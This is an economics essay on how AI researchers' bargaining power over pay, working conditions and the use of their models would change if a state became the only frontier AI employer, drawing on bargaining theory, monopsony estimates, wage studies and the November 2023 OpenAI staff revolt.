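# Outside options and monopsony power when the state is the only frontier AI employer

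## The question, the terms and today's job market for AI researchers

Labor economists trace much of a worker's bargaining power to the other jobs she could take. An employer who knows she can leave for a job nearly as good has a reason to pay her well and listen to her. Researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI models have had excellent alternatives for several years. If one state became the only employer that could build such models, those alternatives would disappear, at least within the researchers' line of work.

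A researcher who helped to train a new model learns that her employer will supply it for domestic surveillance, and says she will resign if the plan goes ahead. In 2026 she could probably find similar work at a competing company for similar pay, and her employer would lose her skills to a rival. If no rival existed, resigning would mean giving up frontier research altogether, and perhaps a good part of her income. Her employer would still have to replace her, but would not have to fear what she might build for someone else. Her threat would be weaker because carrying it out would harm her more and her employer less. She would still have some leverage, and how much would depend on what she was asking for and what else she could do.

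### The terms

A worker's *outside option* is the best alternative she could actually get if she left her job, valued in pay and everything else she cares about. A nurse with a written offer from the hospital across town has a good outside option. If the new job would add two hours to her daily commute, the option is worth less to her, even at the same salary.

A *credible threat* is one that the person making it would be better off carrying out than dropping if the other side refused. Suppose a tenant says that she will move out unless her landlord repairs the heating. He should believe her if she has found another flat at the same rent, but if every other flat in town costs twice as much, he can guess that she will stay. A credible threat can still fail to get the other side to agree. A researcher who finds a project abhorrent may prefer unemployment to working on it, and her employer may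 believe her and let her go.

*Monopsony* is a labor market in which an employer can set pay because workers have few or no good alternatives. In the strict case there is only one employer, like the only mine in a mining town. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, quote Milton Friedman's claim that other employers protect a worker from coercion by her own. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that cut wages by 10 percent would eventually lose all its workers. The estimates that Naidu and Dube review suggest that perhaps 20 to 30 percent would leave, even in large cities in rich countries. Some markets have few employers, job searches take time and effort, and people value the same job differently. Nearly every employer therefore has some monopsony power, and a single state employer of AI researchers would be an extreme case.

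A *frontier AI employer* is an organization with the computing power, staff and permission to develop the most capable AI models. A researcher who specializes in this work is in a similar position to a heart-transplant surgeon. Many clinics would hire the surgeon, but only a few hospitals have the equipment, team and license she needs to do transplants.

The last pair of terms comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization is failing, people can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and object, which he called *voice*. Parents who dislike a school, for example, can move their child elsewhere or complain to the head teacher. Hirschman argued that people rely more on voice when they cannot leave, but that voice works better when they can threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees had both options in November 2023, when most of them threatened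 to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. Together, Hirschman's points imply that a single employer should expect more objections from its researchers but have less reason to heed them.

### Pay, conditions and use

Researchers may bargain over their pay, their working conditions, and how their employer uses what they make. Working conditions include hours, location, freedom to publish and decent treatment by managers. Questions about use include whether a model goes to the military, and with what restrictions.

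Researchers can have power over one of these without having power over the others. An employer can raise one researcher's salary without raising everyone else's and, with more difficulty, can let one researcher live in Zurich. But it cannot both withhold a model from the army to satisfy one researcher and supply it to satisfy another. A decision about use applies to everyone, so a researcher's objection has to outweigh the wishes of the customer and of the colleagues who do not mind. A state that badly needed its researchers might therefore pay them very well and still refuse to discuss what it did with their models.

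Disputes over how AI is used already happen, although the best-known so far was between a company and a government. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national defense, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. This account comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab.

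Researchers left OpenAI over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) recounts. They were able to build a new employer instead of persuading their old one because investors would fund it and no government prevented it.

Anthropic's current employees have a great deal of money at stake but little formal control. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of stock that carries voting rights only on certain limited matters and no economic rights. The co-founders' own company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a separate trust will generally choose the majority of the board.

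### Who hires frontier researchers in late 2026

In early 2026, jhallard counted three or four frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI", Elon Musk's AI company. The same names still lead in late 2026. Meta has the computing power and hires from all the others, but jhallard judged that it had not regained a position alongside the top US labs. Meta's ranking hardly matters to a researcher thinking of resigning, since she could do much the same work there.

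About a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, according to a recruiter's estimate reported in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Not all of them are at the frontier; jhallard put Chinese labs about seven months behind American ones. The two countries probably form separate labor markets with some movement between them, because many researchers in one could not easily work in the other or would not want to. Still, if a state absorbed every lab on its own territory, foreign labs would remain, so its monopsony would depend on how far it could stop researchers from leaving the country.

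Researchers move often within each market. California does not enforce noncompete clauses, contract terms that bar a worker from joining a competitor for a set time, so researchers there can change labs at will. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentator's essay on who sets AI salaries, cites a count by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same count puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, mostly because the lab was hiring so fast. Its research staff grew by about 150 percent over the period, so at least three in five had arrived within the year, and the median could not have been much higher however long the others had stayed.

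Retention figures are an older but better guide to how many people leave. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports a May 2025 study by SignalFire, which followed employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after being hired, 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Pay alone does not explain that pattern, since people can prefer their current job to an outside option that pays far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to match Meta's largest offers and said that several of his employees turned Meta down.

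Chinese researchers change employers in much the same way. Over the past year, nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds the company's foundation models. ChinaTechNews reports that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, a direct competitor.

### What they earn, and why

The published pay figures measure different things. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, plus stock, for staff software engineering roles at Anthropic. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, across a workforce of 4,000. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee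 per month on pay. The last two figures are company-wide averages, and individual pay varies enormously. jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th.

Pay figures for the very top researchers are less reliable. Reports in July 2025 said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the offers were real, but Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of compensation. Chinese reports also disagree. ChinaTechNews puts top annual packages at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), while *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company. The article's more informative example is an ordinary researcher who went from 1 million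 to 3 million yuan a year by changing employers. His colleagues had thought a 50 percent raise was a bold guess.

宁 argues that buyers bid for top researchers according to what they would lose if a competitor hired them. If so, part of a top researcher's pay is a defensive premium that would disappear if there were no competitors. Another part would remain, because a failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan in computing costs, and a researcher who prevents one saves that money for any employer, including a monopolist. 宁 gives no measurements that would support putting a percentage on either part. But the argument does suggest that a single employer could cut pay a long way even while the researchers' work remained valuable to it.

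### What already holds people in place

Leaving an employer already costs researchers money, because much of their pay comes as stock options and similar awards that typically vest, or become theirs to keep, only over several years of service. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and vested options accounted for only $50.1 billion of that, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If all the holders left, they would forfeit roughly the remaining $48 billion. Spread evenly over 5,300 employees, that is about $9 million each, though the filing does not show who holds what and early employees probably hold most of it. A rich competitor can make up such a loss with a signing bonus, but there would be no competitor to do so if the state were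 the only employer.

Vested stock makes it easier to quit once people can sell it. jhallard notes that a surprising number of core researchers already have fortunes in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they care more about the mission and interesting work than about another million. They can afford to resign on principle without another job lined up. Anthropic's newer staff are not yet in that position. When the company goes public, eligible holders may transfer up to 10 percent of their covered shares from the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company releases its 2026 results.

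Visa rules narrow the choice of employers for foreign researchers. A researcher whose right to stay in the United States depends on her employer's sponsorship needs a new sponsor before she can safely quit, so her outside options are limited to companies willing and able to sponsor her. The same rules also affect employers. Anthropic listed the Trump administration's immigration policy as a business risk in its filing, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*.

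Cost also makes it hard for researchers to start a frontier lab, as Anthropic's founders did. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips in the coming years. Researchers still leave to found companies, and investors still back them, but few of those companies could train a frontier model. For most researchers, the realistic outside option is therefore a job at one of a handful of existing labs, and a few mergers or government orders could remove that option.

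### No state has this position yet

No government is the only employer of frontier AI researchers in its country. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) was still calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Evidence on how nationalization would affect researchers has to come from other labor markets, past state weapons programs and partial measures governments have already taken, none of which is a close match.

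A state could become the only employer of frontier AI researchers by seizing the companies or merging them into one program. It could also do so more slowly, through the equity stakes, procurement dependence, export controls and allocation of computing power that Kalash (2026) describes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* It could then protect that position by refusing licenses to newcomers, moving the work to closed cities, restricting travel and requiring a security clearance for every research job. It could also hold researchers who leave to noncompete clauses and lifelong duties of secrecy.

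## How another job offer becomes bargaining power

How much researchers would lose if offers from rival labs disappeared depends on how an offer raises pay. Economists have two accounts of this. In one, any improvement in a worker's outside option raises her pay. In the other, an offer raises her pay only if it is good enough that she would take it.

To compare them, suppose a researcher adds 10 to her lab's output each year, where a unit might be $100,000. A rival lab offers her a job worth 7. The best job she could get outside frontier AI, perhaps teaching at a university, is worth 2. These numbers and everything calculated from them are illustrative.

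### Sharing the surplus

The older account goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. If the researcher and the lab agree on her pay, she gets more than her fallback, *b*, and the lab keeps what is left of her output, *y*. Together they gain y − b, which economists call the surplus. Nash argued that two rational and equally skilled bargainers would choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If her pay is *w*, her gain is w − b and the lab's is y − w, assuming that the lab gets nothing when she leaves. Economists often add a weight β, between 0 and 1, for her bargaining power, and maximize

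(w − b)^β × (y − w)^(1 − β).

At the maximum, β/(w − b) equals (1 − β)/(y − w). Rearranging gives

pay = b + β(y − b).

She gets her fallback plus a share β of the surplus. If β is 0.5 and her fallback is the rival's offer of 7, she earns 7 + 0.5 × (10 − 7) = 8.5. If the rival disappears, her fallback is the job worth 2, and her pay falls to 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6.

Each one-unit drop in a worker's fallback lowers her pay by 1 − β, so workers with the least bargaining power of their own (the lowest β) depend most on their fallbacks. With β at 0.1, losing the rival employer would cut her pay from 7.3 to 2.8.

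### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling itself, which Nash had left out. In his model the two sides take turns making offers, and the side that receives an offer either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Both want to settle because delay leaves them both worse off.

Suppose each round of delay makes any deal worth 10 percent less to both sides. The proposer only has to offer the other side what it could get by refusing and proposing next, which is 90 percent of a proposer's share. If that share is x, then 1 − x = 0.9x, so x is about 0.53. The small advantage of going first shrinks as the rounds get shorter, and two equally patient sides end up splitting the output equally, with 5 for the researcher and 5 for the lab.

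The more patient side gets a larger share. A lab that loses value from delay three times as fast as the researcher would have to give her three quarters of the surplus. A lab racing a competitor to release a model is probably impatient, so removing the competitor might also weaken her bargaining position by making her employer more patient, unless the state is racing another country.

Now suppose she can break off the talks and take another job whenever she has refused an offer. If she threatened to leave for the job worth 2, the lab would not believe her, because she can get 5 by continuing to bargain. But she would take the rival's offer of 7 rather than accept 5, so the lab has to pay her 7 (or slightly more) to keep her. It does not have to pay 8.5, because at 7 she no longer has a reason to leave. Her pay is therefore the larger of 5 and the value of her outside option. When the rival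 disappears, her pay falls from 7 to 5.

If the rival had offered only 4.5, losing that offer would not have lowered her pay under alternating offers, but it would still have lowered it from 7.25 to 6 under the Nash formula.

### Why the models differ

The two models differ over what happens while the researcher and the lab disagree. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets while a dispute lasts. *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, by Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, gives the example of two people dividing 80, each with a disagreement point of 20. They have only 40 to bargain over, because each is already sure of 20. If one of them instead has an outside option of 20, she must walk away to get it. She then has 20, the other person has nothing, and the remaining 60 is lost. She would be foolish to do that when she could have had 40.

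The calculation that gave 8.5 used the rival's offer as the researcher's disagreement point, as though she could collect the rival's salary while she negotiated with her own lab. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that this is common practice in models of wage negotiations. The formula is sound, since Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The difficulty is in choosing the right value for b.

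The survey by Binmore and colleagues distinguishes three ways in which talks can fail. One side can quit, the talks can drag on, or an outside event can end them. If the researcher's main worry is delay, b should be her income during the dispute, as with a union bargaining during a strike. If her main worry is that an outside event will end the talks, b should be what she would get afterward. For example, a reorganization might abolish her post and force her to move to the rival. In that case the rival's 7 does belong in the formula.

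Delay and the risk that talks collapse can both matter at once. If the monthly chance of collapse equals the monthly rate at which delay reduces a deal's value, the survey's formula sets b to half of what she would get if talks collapsed. With the rival, b is 3.5 and the bargained pay is 6.75, but she could get 7 by leaving, so the lab pays 7. Without the rival, b is 1 and her pay is 5.5.

The alternating-offers model probably better describes a researcher who already has a job and wants a raise. She keeps working at her old salary while she negotiates, so the delay hardly hurts the lab and it can keep refusing. Once she has an offer she prefers to her current job, the lab risks losing her if it refuses.

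The result depends on the bargaining rules. In the version above, she always hears one last offer from her lab before she leaves. The survey describes another version, by Avner Shaked, in which a bargainer can leave as soon as the other side turns her down, as in a quick deal over the telephone. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some the other side believes her when she calls an offer final. A researcher whose rival offer expires at midnight may be in a similar position.

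### What people do in the laboratory

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two predictions about how an outside option affects a bargain. The conventional one used the outside option as the disagreement point. The other, from the alternating-offers model, was that the option would not affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. The alternating-offers prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

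Brekke and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme outside options. They assigned some of the options at random and had participants earn others in a contest. Either way, an outside option changed the division only if it was worth more than the holder would otherwise have got.

Their experiment also showed an effect that neither model predicts. Some participants had earned the right to contribute more of the money being bargained over, although their contribution was worth nothing to them outside the deal. Participants who made the opening offer got more if they had contributed more than the other side. Researchers who built a model may likewise feel entitled to a larger share of what it earns, and hold out for it, even if they have nowhere else to build one. The effect did not appear among participants who responded to an opening offer, so it may not help researchers whose employer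 makes the first move.

Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, studied deals that nobody could enforce. They compared "split-the-difference", in which people share the gain over what each would get without a deal, with "deal-me-out", in which they share the whole amount equally if both still come out ahead. A version of deal-me-out fitted the results best. As in alternating offers, a poor alternative does not reduce a person's share under this rule.

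People also exploit a strong bargaining position less than they could. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one person's payoff was more than half of the total. Even so, participants responded to their bargaining positions less than theory predicted. Habits of fairness might therefore limit how far a researcher's pay falls when she loses her rival offer. But the experiment used small sums in a laboratory, and a finance ministry may be less reluctant than a student to press its advantage.

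### From pay to the use of her work

The same numbers apply to the earlier case of a researcher who threatens to resign over a domestic surveillance contract. Suppose she is content with her pay, which the lab has fixed at 7.5 for everyone in her grade. She dislikes the contract as much as a pay cut of 2, and dropping it would cost the lab 2.2. The possible outcomes are worth the following to each side.

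| Outcome | Worth to her | Worth to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps the contract and she stays at 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| The lab drops the contract and she stays at 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| She leaves for the rival lab | 7 | 0 |
| She leaves for a job outside frontier AI | 2 | 0 |
| The lab keeps the contract and raises her pay to 9 | 7 | 1 |
| The lab drops the contract and cuts her pay to 7 | 7 | 0.8 |

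While the rival exists, her threat to leave is credible, because the rival's job is worth 7 to her and staying is worth 5.5. If her pay is fixed, the lab drops the contract, because doing so leaves it with 0.3 and losing her would leave it with nothing. Without the rival, she would be giving up 5.5 for a job worth 2. The lab knows she will stay, so it refuses to drop the contract.

A rival offer's power to stop the surveillance depends on the fixed salary. If the lab can change the researcher's pay, it will keep the contract, go ahead with the surveillance, and give her a raise of 1.5, or slightly more, to make staying as good as leaving. The raise costs the lab less than the 2.2 it would lose by dropping the contract. Even if it dropped the contract and cut her pay, it would be left with only 0.8, against 1 if it keeps the contract and pays the raise.

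With one researcher and flexible pay, the outcome depends on whether she dislikes the use more than the lab values it. Her dislike amounts to 2 and the lab would lose 2.2 by dropping the contract, so both can do better with the contract and a raise than without the contract. Her outside option affects only the size of the raise. If her dislike were 4, the lab would have to pay her 11 to keep her, which is more than she adds to its output, so it would drop the contract instead.

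A second objector can also change the result. Suppose a colleague has the same output, pay, offer and objection. The lab would now have to spend 3 on raises to keep them both. Dropping the contract would still cost 2.2, so the lab drops it. This is one reason for researchers to object together, since each additional objector increases the amount the lab would have to spend on raises but not the cost of dropping the contract. Each of them still needs another job offer, though. Without the rival, both would stay at 7.5 and the lab could refuse them both.

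A researcher who thinks a weapon is monstrous may refuse to work on it at any price, and offering her a bonus may make her angrier. Her pay is in effect fixed, even if the lab is willing to raise it, because a raise would not win her consent. Employers may also be unable to raise one person's pay, because of a civil-service pay scale or because everyone else would ask for the same. Leverage over pay becomes leverage over how the AI is used when the employer cannot buy off the objectors for less than the concession would cost, and when the objectors would be better off leaving than giving in.

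Without the rival, the researcher must object more strongly to the use before her threat to leave is credible. At a salary of 7.5, she would leave for the rival if the use bothered her by more than 0.5. If her only alternative were the outside job worth 2, it would have to bother her by more than 5.5, so only people with very strong objections would leave. If a monopoly employer cut her pay to 5, her threat would become more credible, because she would then leave over anything that bothered her by more than 3. A state that cared mainly about controlling the technology might therefore do better to keep salaries high.

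She also has to be hard to replace. With pay fixed at 7.5, dropping the contract leaves the lab with only 0.3. If the lab could replace her with someone who brought in more than 0.3 after salary, it would, and her threat would fail even though she meant it. The replacement need not be nearly as good as she is. Someone who added 8 for the same salary would leave the lab with 0.5, and an AI system that could do part of her work might have the same effect.

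Such a replacement would hardly affect her pay. In the Nash formula, a replacement worth 0.5 reduces the surplus from 3 to 2.5 and her pay from 8.5 to 8.25. Under alternating offers she still gets 7, because the lab earns more by matching the rival's offer than by replacing her. Her leverage over the contract disappears, however, because the concession would have used up nearly all of the lab's gain from employing her. A well-paid researcher can therefore have little leverage to make demands about use, and her salary is poor evidence of what her employer would concede.

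### Evidence from actual wages

Economists have studied how wages respond to changes in what people get without a job and to changes in the offers they get from other employers.

The best evidence on how the option of unemployment affects wages comes from Austria. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller used four large reforms of unemployment benefits. Each reform made unemployment less costly for some workers than for others, so they could compare changes in the two groups' wages. The Nash formula, with unemployment as the fallback, implied that an extra dollar of benefits would raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. Wages actually rose by less than one cent, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than three cents. Wages barely moved even among people likely to be unemployed for a long time.

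This is roughly what we would expect under alternating offers. If a worker can already get more by bargaining than by being unemployed, a somewhat higher unemployment benefit does not make her threat to quit more believable. In the running example without the rival, raising the value of the job outside frontier AI from 2 to 3 would increase her pay from 6 to 6.5 under the Nash formula but leave it at 5 under alternating offers.

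Fallbacks outside frontier AI can still matter. The Austrian workers had other employers to go to, but if a state had no domestic competitor and most of the bargaining power, its researchers might have little except their fallbacks to keep up their pay. With β at 0.1, the researcher could get only 1 by bargaining, so the job worth 2 would set her pay, and a change in that job's value would change her pay by the same amount.

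Better evidence on rival offers comes from Denmark. Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon used monthly records covering all employees at Danish firms, in a study summarized in Caldwell's *Essays on Imperfect Competition in the Labor Market* (2019). When other firms want more programmers, programmers are usually worth more to their current employers too, so a raise may have nothing to do with outside options. To separate these explanations, Caldwell and Harmon relied on the fact that people hear about jobs from former colleagues. Two similar workers at the same firm may have former colleagues at different companies, and when one of those companies starts hiring, only one of the two workers is likely to hear about it.

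Ten extra openings at former colleagues' firms made a worker 15 percent more likely to change jobs that month and raised her earnings over the year by about $50 on average. That average is small, but most people did not renegotiate. If the whole gain went to those who did, their base pay rose by about 11 percent. People who stayed with their employers gained about a fifth as much as those who moved, whereas they would have gained nothing if employers had posted a wage and never bargained.

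The effect on professionals was twice that on technicians and nearly five times that on the least skilled workers. Caldwell attributes the difference mostly to how employers set pay, since renegotiation is more common in skilled work. She and Harmon also tested whether the results merely reflected demand for certain skills. If they did, hiring at the firms of future colleagues, whom the workers had not yet met, should have had a similar effect, but it did not.

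The Danish study suggests that losing rival offers would hurt even AI researchers who never meant to leave, but it is weak evidence of how much. Hearing about ten vacancies changes someone's prospects only slightly, and Danish professionals who heard about fewer openings could still work for employers across the economy. The average effect may also understate the loss to researchers at frontier labs, who probably use outside offers far more aggressively than the average Dane.

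In a second study, Caldwell and Oren Danieli used a one percent sample of German workers to build an index of how many relevant jobs each person had. The index was high if similar people worked in many different places, industries and occupations, and low if they clustered in a few. It did not use wages, so earning a lot could not by itself make it high. The index predicted how quickly people recovered from mass layoffs.

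Caldwell and Danieli tested whether better alternatives raise pay by studying small towns that got high-speed train stations because they lay between large cities. The stations let residents commute to more jobs without making them more productive in the ones they had. They also compared workers in the same industry whose local areas offered different alternatives. Both methods gave similar results, with a one-point rise in the index increasing wages by about 17 to 32 percent.

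The index works like a logarithm, so a worker whose relevant jobs were all equally likely would lose about 0.7 points if half of them disappeared. On those estimates, her pay would fall by roughly 11 to 20 percent. Extending the calculation to the loss of every rival lab would be reckless. The German index also counts jobs outside a worker's own industry, which for a frontier researcher could include jobs in finance or biotechnology.

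*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between workers whom higher pay draws from a firm's competitors and those who would otherwise not have worked at all. With a single employer, workers can only choose whether to work for it. In the AI case, the alternative includes every job outside the frontier. The German and Danish results suggest that losing the competitors would matter a good deal. The Austrian result suggests that a modest improvement in the alternative to work would do little to make up for that loss.

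An employer must also know about an offer, or at least suspect one. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, traces employers' power over wages to their imperfect information about workers' alternatives. An employer that cannot tell who has a good offer may refuse a raise to someone who then leaves, even though both would have preferred a deal. It may also give a raise to someone who is bluffing. When other labs are known to be hiring, a researcher can hint at an offer she does not have. If the state controlled every frontier job, it would know that she had no other frontier offer, though it might still be unsure how willing she was to leave for other work, such as teaching.

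### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. The board controlled OpenAI through a nonprofit, and neither investors nor staff could vote it out.

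Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend. On Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video company Twitch, to run OpenAI temporarily. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft and that colleagues would join them.

In a letter to the board published on Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They added that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match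 their pay.

The board conceded late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and was joined by two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. The staff got most of what they wanted, since they had asked for the whole board to leave.

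Microsoft's offer was unusually good. Employees could expect the same pay, managers and colleagues, and much the same work. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology, so the new group would not have started from nothing. An ordinary rival could have offered a researcher a good job, but probably could not have hired nearly the whole staff in one week. The letter also helped employees coordinate. Leaving alone to follow Altman would have been risky, but each new signature made it more likely that the rest of the team would go too.

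The board had no replacement for 700 people. Reuters reported that week that the board had approached Anthropic's Dario Amodei about taking over and merging the two companies, and that he had declined. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company that could do very little, and they might have accepted that. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A credible threat to leave does not work on an employer who would rather see the project end, and for a few days it was unclear whether the board felt that way.

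It is less clear that most of the signatories would have gone to Microsoft. Business Insider reported the following month that many of them had not wanted to, and quoted one employee as saying that nobody did. The letter may have been partly a bluff, but the board could not easily tell. Binmore and colleagues describe how a bargainer in a weak position can gain by acting as a strong one would. The threat was plausible only because Microsoft had made its offer publicly.

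Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees stood to lose a great deal of money if he did not return. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had heard they must choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. The board had also given almost no explanation for the dismissal, and investors were pressing for his return. Employees were already threatening to resign before Microsoft announced its offer, so the offer did not start the revolt, but it probably made the threat much harder to dismiss.

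The dispute was about who should run OpenAI, and most of the powerful people involved were on the employees' side. The employees' demand did not require Microsoft or the investors to give up a profitable contract. A demand to keep a model out of a surveillance program would have set employees against a paying customer, and the pending share sale would have given them a reason to keep quiet. If the state had been the only frontier AI employer, they also could not have left for Microsoft.

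## What a single employer can do to pay and conditions

The bargaining models covered one researcher negotiating over one job. A government that employed thousands of researchers would probably set a single pay rate for each grade. Monopsony theory describes this kind of employer. It can choose any rate, but the less it pays, the fewer people will work for it.

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist, introduced the word "monopsony" in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). A classicist had suggested it to her, and its Greek roots mean roughly "single buyer of fish relish". Caldwell and colleagues point out that a similar Greek word, for a soldier's pay, would have suited the idea better, because armies are classic monopsonies. Kline recounts that for much of the twentieth century economists thought the theory applied mainly to special cases such as company towns. Interest revived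 in the 1990s, after research found that higher minimum wages led to surprisingly few job losses.

Economists now usually measure an employer's power by how many staff it would lose if it cut pay, which Robinson also emphasized. This measure, the *labor supply elasticity to the employer* (ε), is the percentage change in the staff an employer can keep and attract when it changes pay by one percent. If an employer would lose 20 percent of its staff by cutting pay 10 percent, ε is 2.

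### How the employer sets pay

Suppose again that each researcher adds 10 to output, and that one employer controls all frontier work. Some people would do the work for very little, while others have good jobs elsewhere and would need higher pay. Each extra unit of pay attracts another 100 researchers, so the employer can hire 500 at a pay of 5 and 1,000 at a pay of 10. Doubling pay doubles the staff, so ε equals 1. These numbers are illustrative.

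At a pay of 5, the employer has 500 researchers and keeps 5 of the 10 each one adds, or 2,500 in all. To attract one more, it would have to raise everyone's pay to 5.01. She would add 10 but increase the pay bill by 10.01, which is her own 5.01 plus 5 in raises for the other 500, so the employer stops at 500. If it paid 4 or 6, it would keep only 2,400.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Hiring one more person costs her pay, *w*, plus the raise that everyone else gets, which works out at w/ε. The employer hires until that cost equals what the last worker adds, her *marginal revenue product* or MRP:

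MRP = w + w/ε, and therefore w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε).

If ε, the elasticity of labor supply to the employer, is 4, pay is 80 percent of what the last worker adds, and if ε is 1, it is 50 percent. The gap between pay and what the last worker adds is the *markdown*. In a perfectly competitive market, ε is infinite and the markdown is zero.

The employer also hires fewer people. Under perfect competition, all 1,000 researchers would have worked at the frontier for 10 each. With a single employer, half of them do something else, even though their work at the frontier would have been worth more than the pay needed to attract them. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, compare a single buyer who lowers the price by buying less to a monopolist who raises it by selling less.

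An employer like this is likely to complain of a shortage of workers. As Kline explains, it makes money on every worker and would hire more at the current wage, but nobody else will work for that. It could end the shortage by raising pay, but that would cost more than the new staff would be worth to it. A government that said it could not find enough AI researchers might simply be underpaying them.

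The loss of jobs comes from paying everyone the same. If the employer knew the lowest pay each researcher would accept and could offer her exactly that, it could hire all 1,000 without raising anyone else's pay. Pay would still average 5, but the employer would keep 5,000 instead of 2,500, and no researcher would be better off than in her next-best job. A rigid pay scale can therefore protect researchers from an employer that knows their alternatives well.

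Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies that estimate ε for actual employers. The median estimate was 1.9, and half lay between 1.2 and 3.7. By the formula, pay at the median would be about 66 percent of what the last worker adds. In one of the most careful studies, a Mexican federal program randomly varied the salaries it offered when recruiting, and the response implied an elasticity of 2.15. But nearly all the employers in these studies, including the Mexican government, had competitors.

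### Four employers and one

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market's jobs are among a few employers. They square each employer's percentage share of the jobs and add up the results. Four equal employers score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a single employer scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large employers more weight, so four employers score 5,200 if one has 70 percent of the jobs and the others have 10 percent each.

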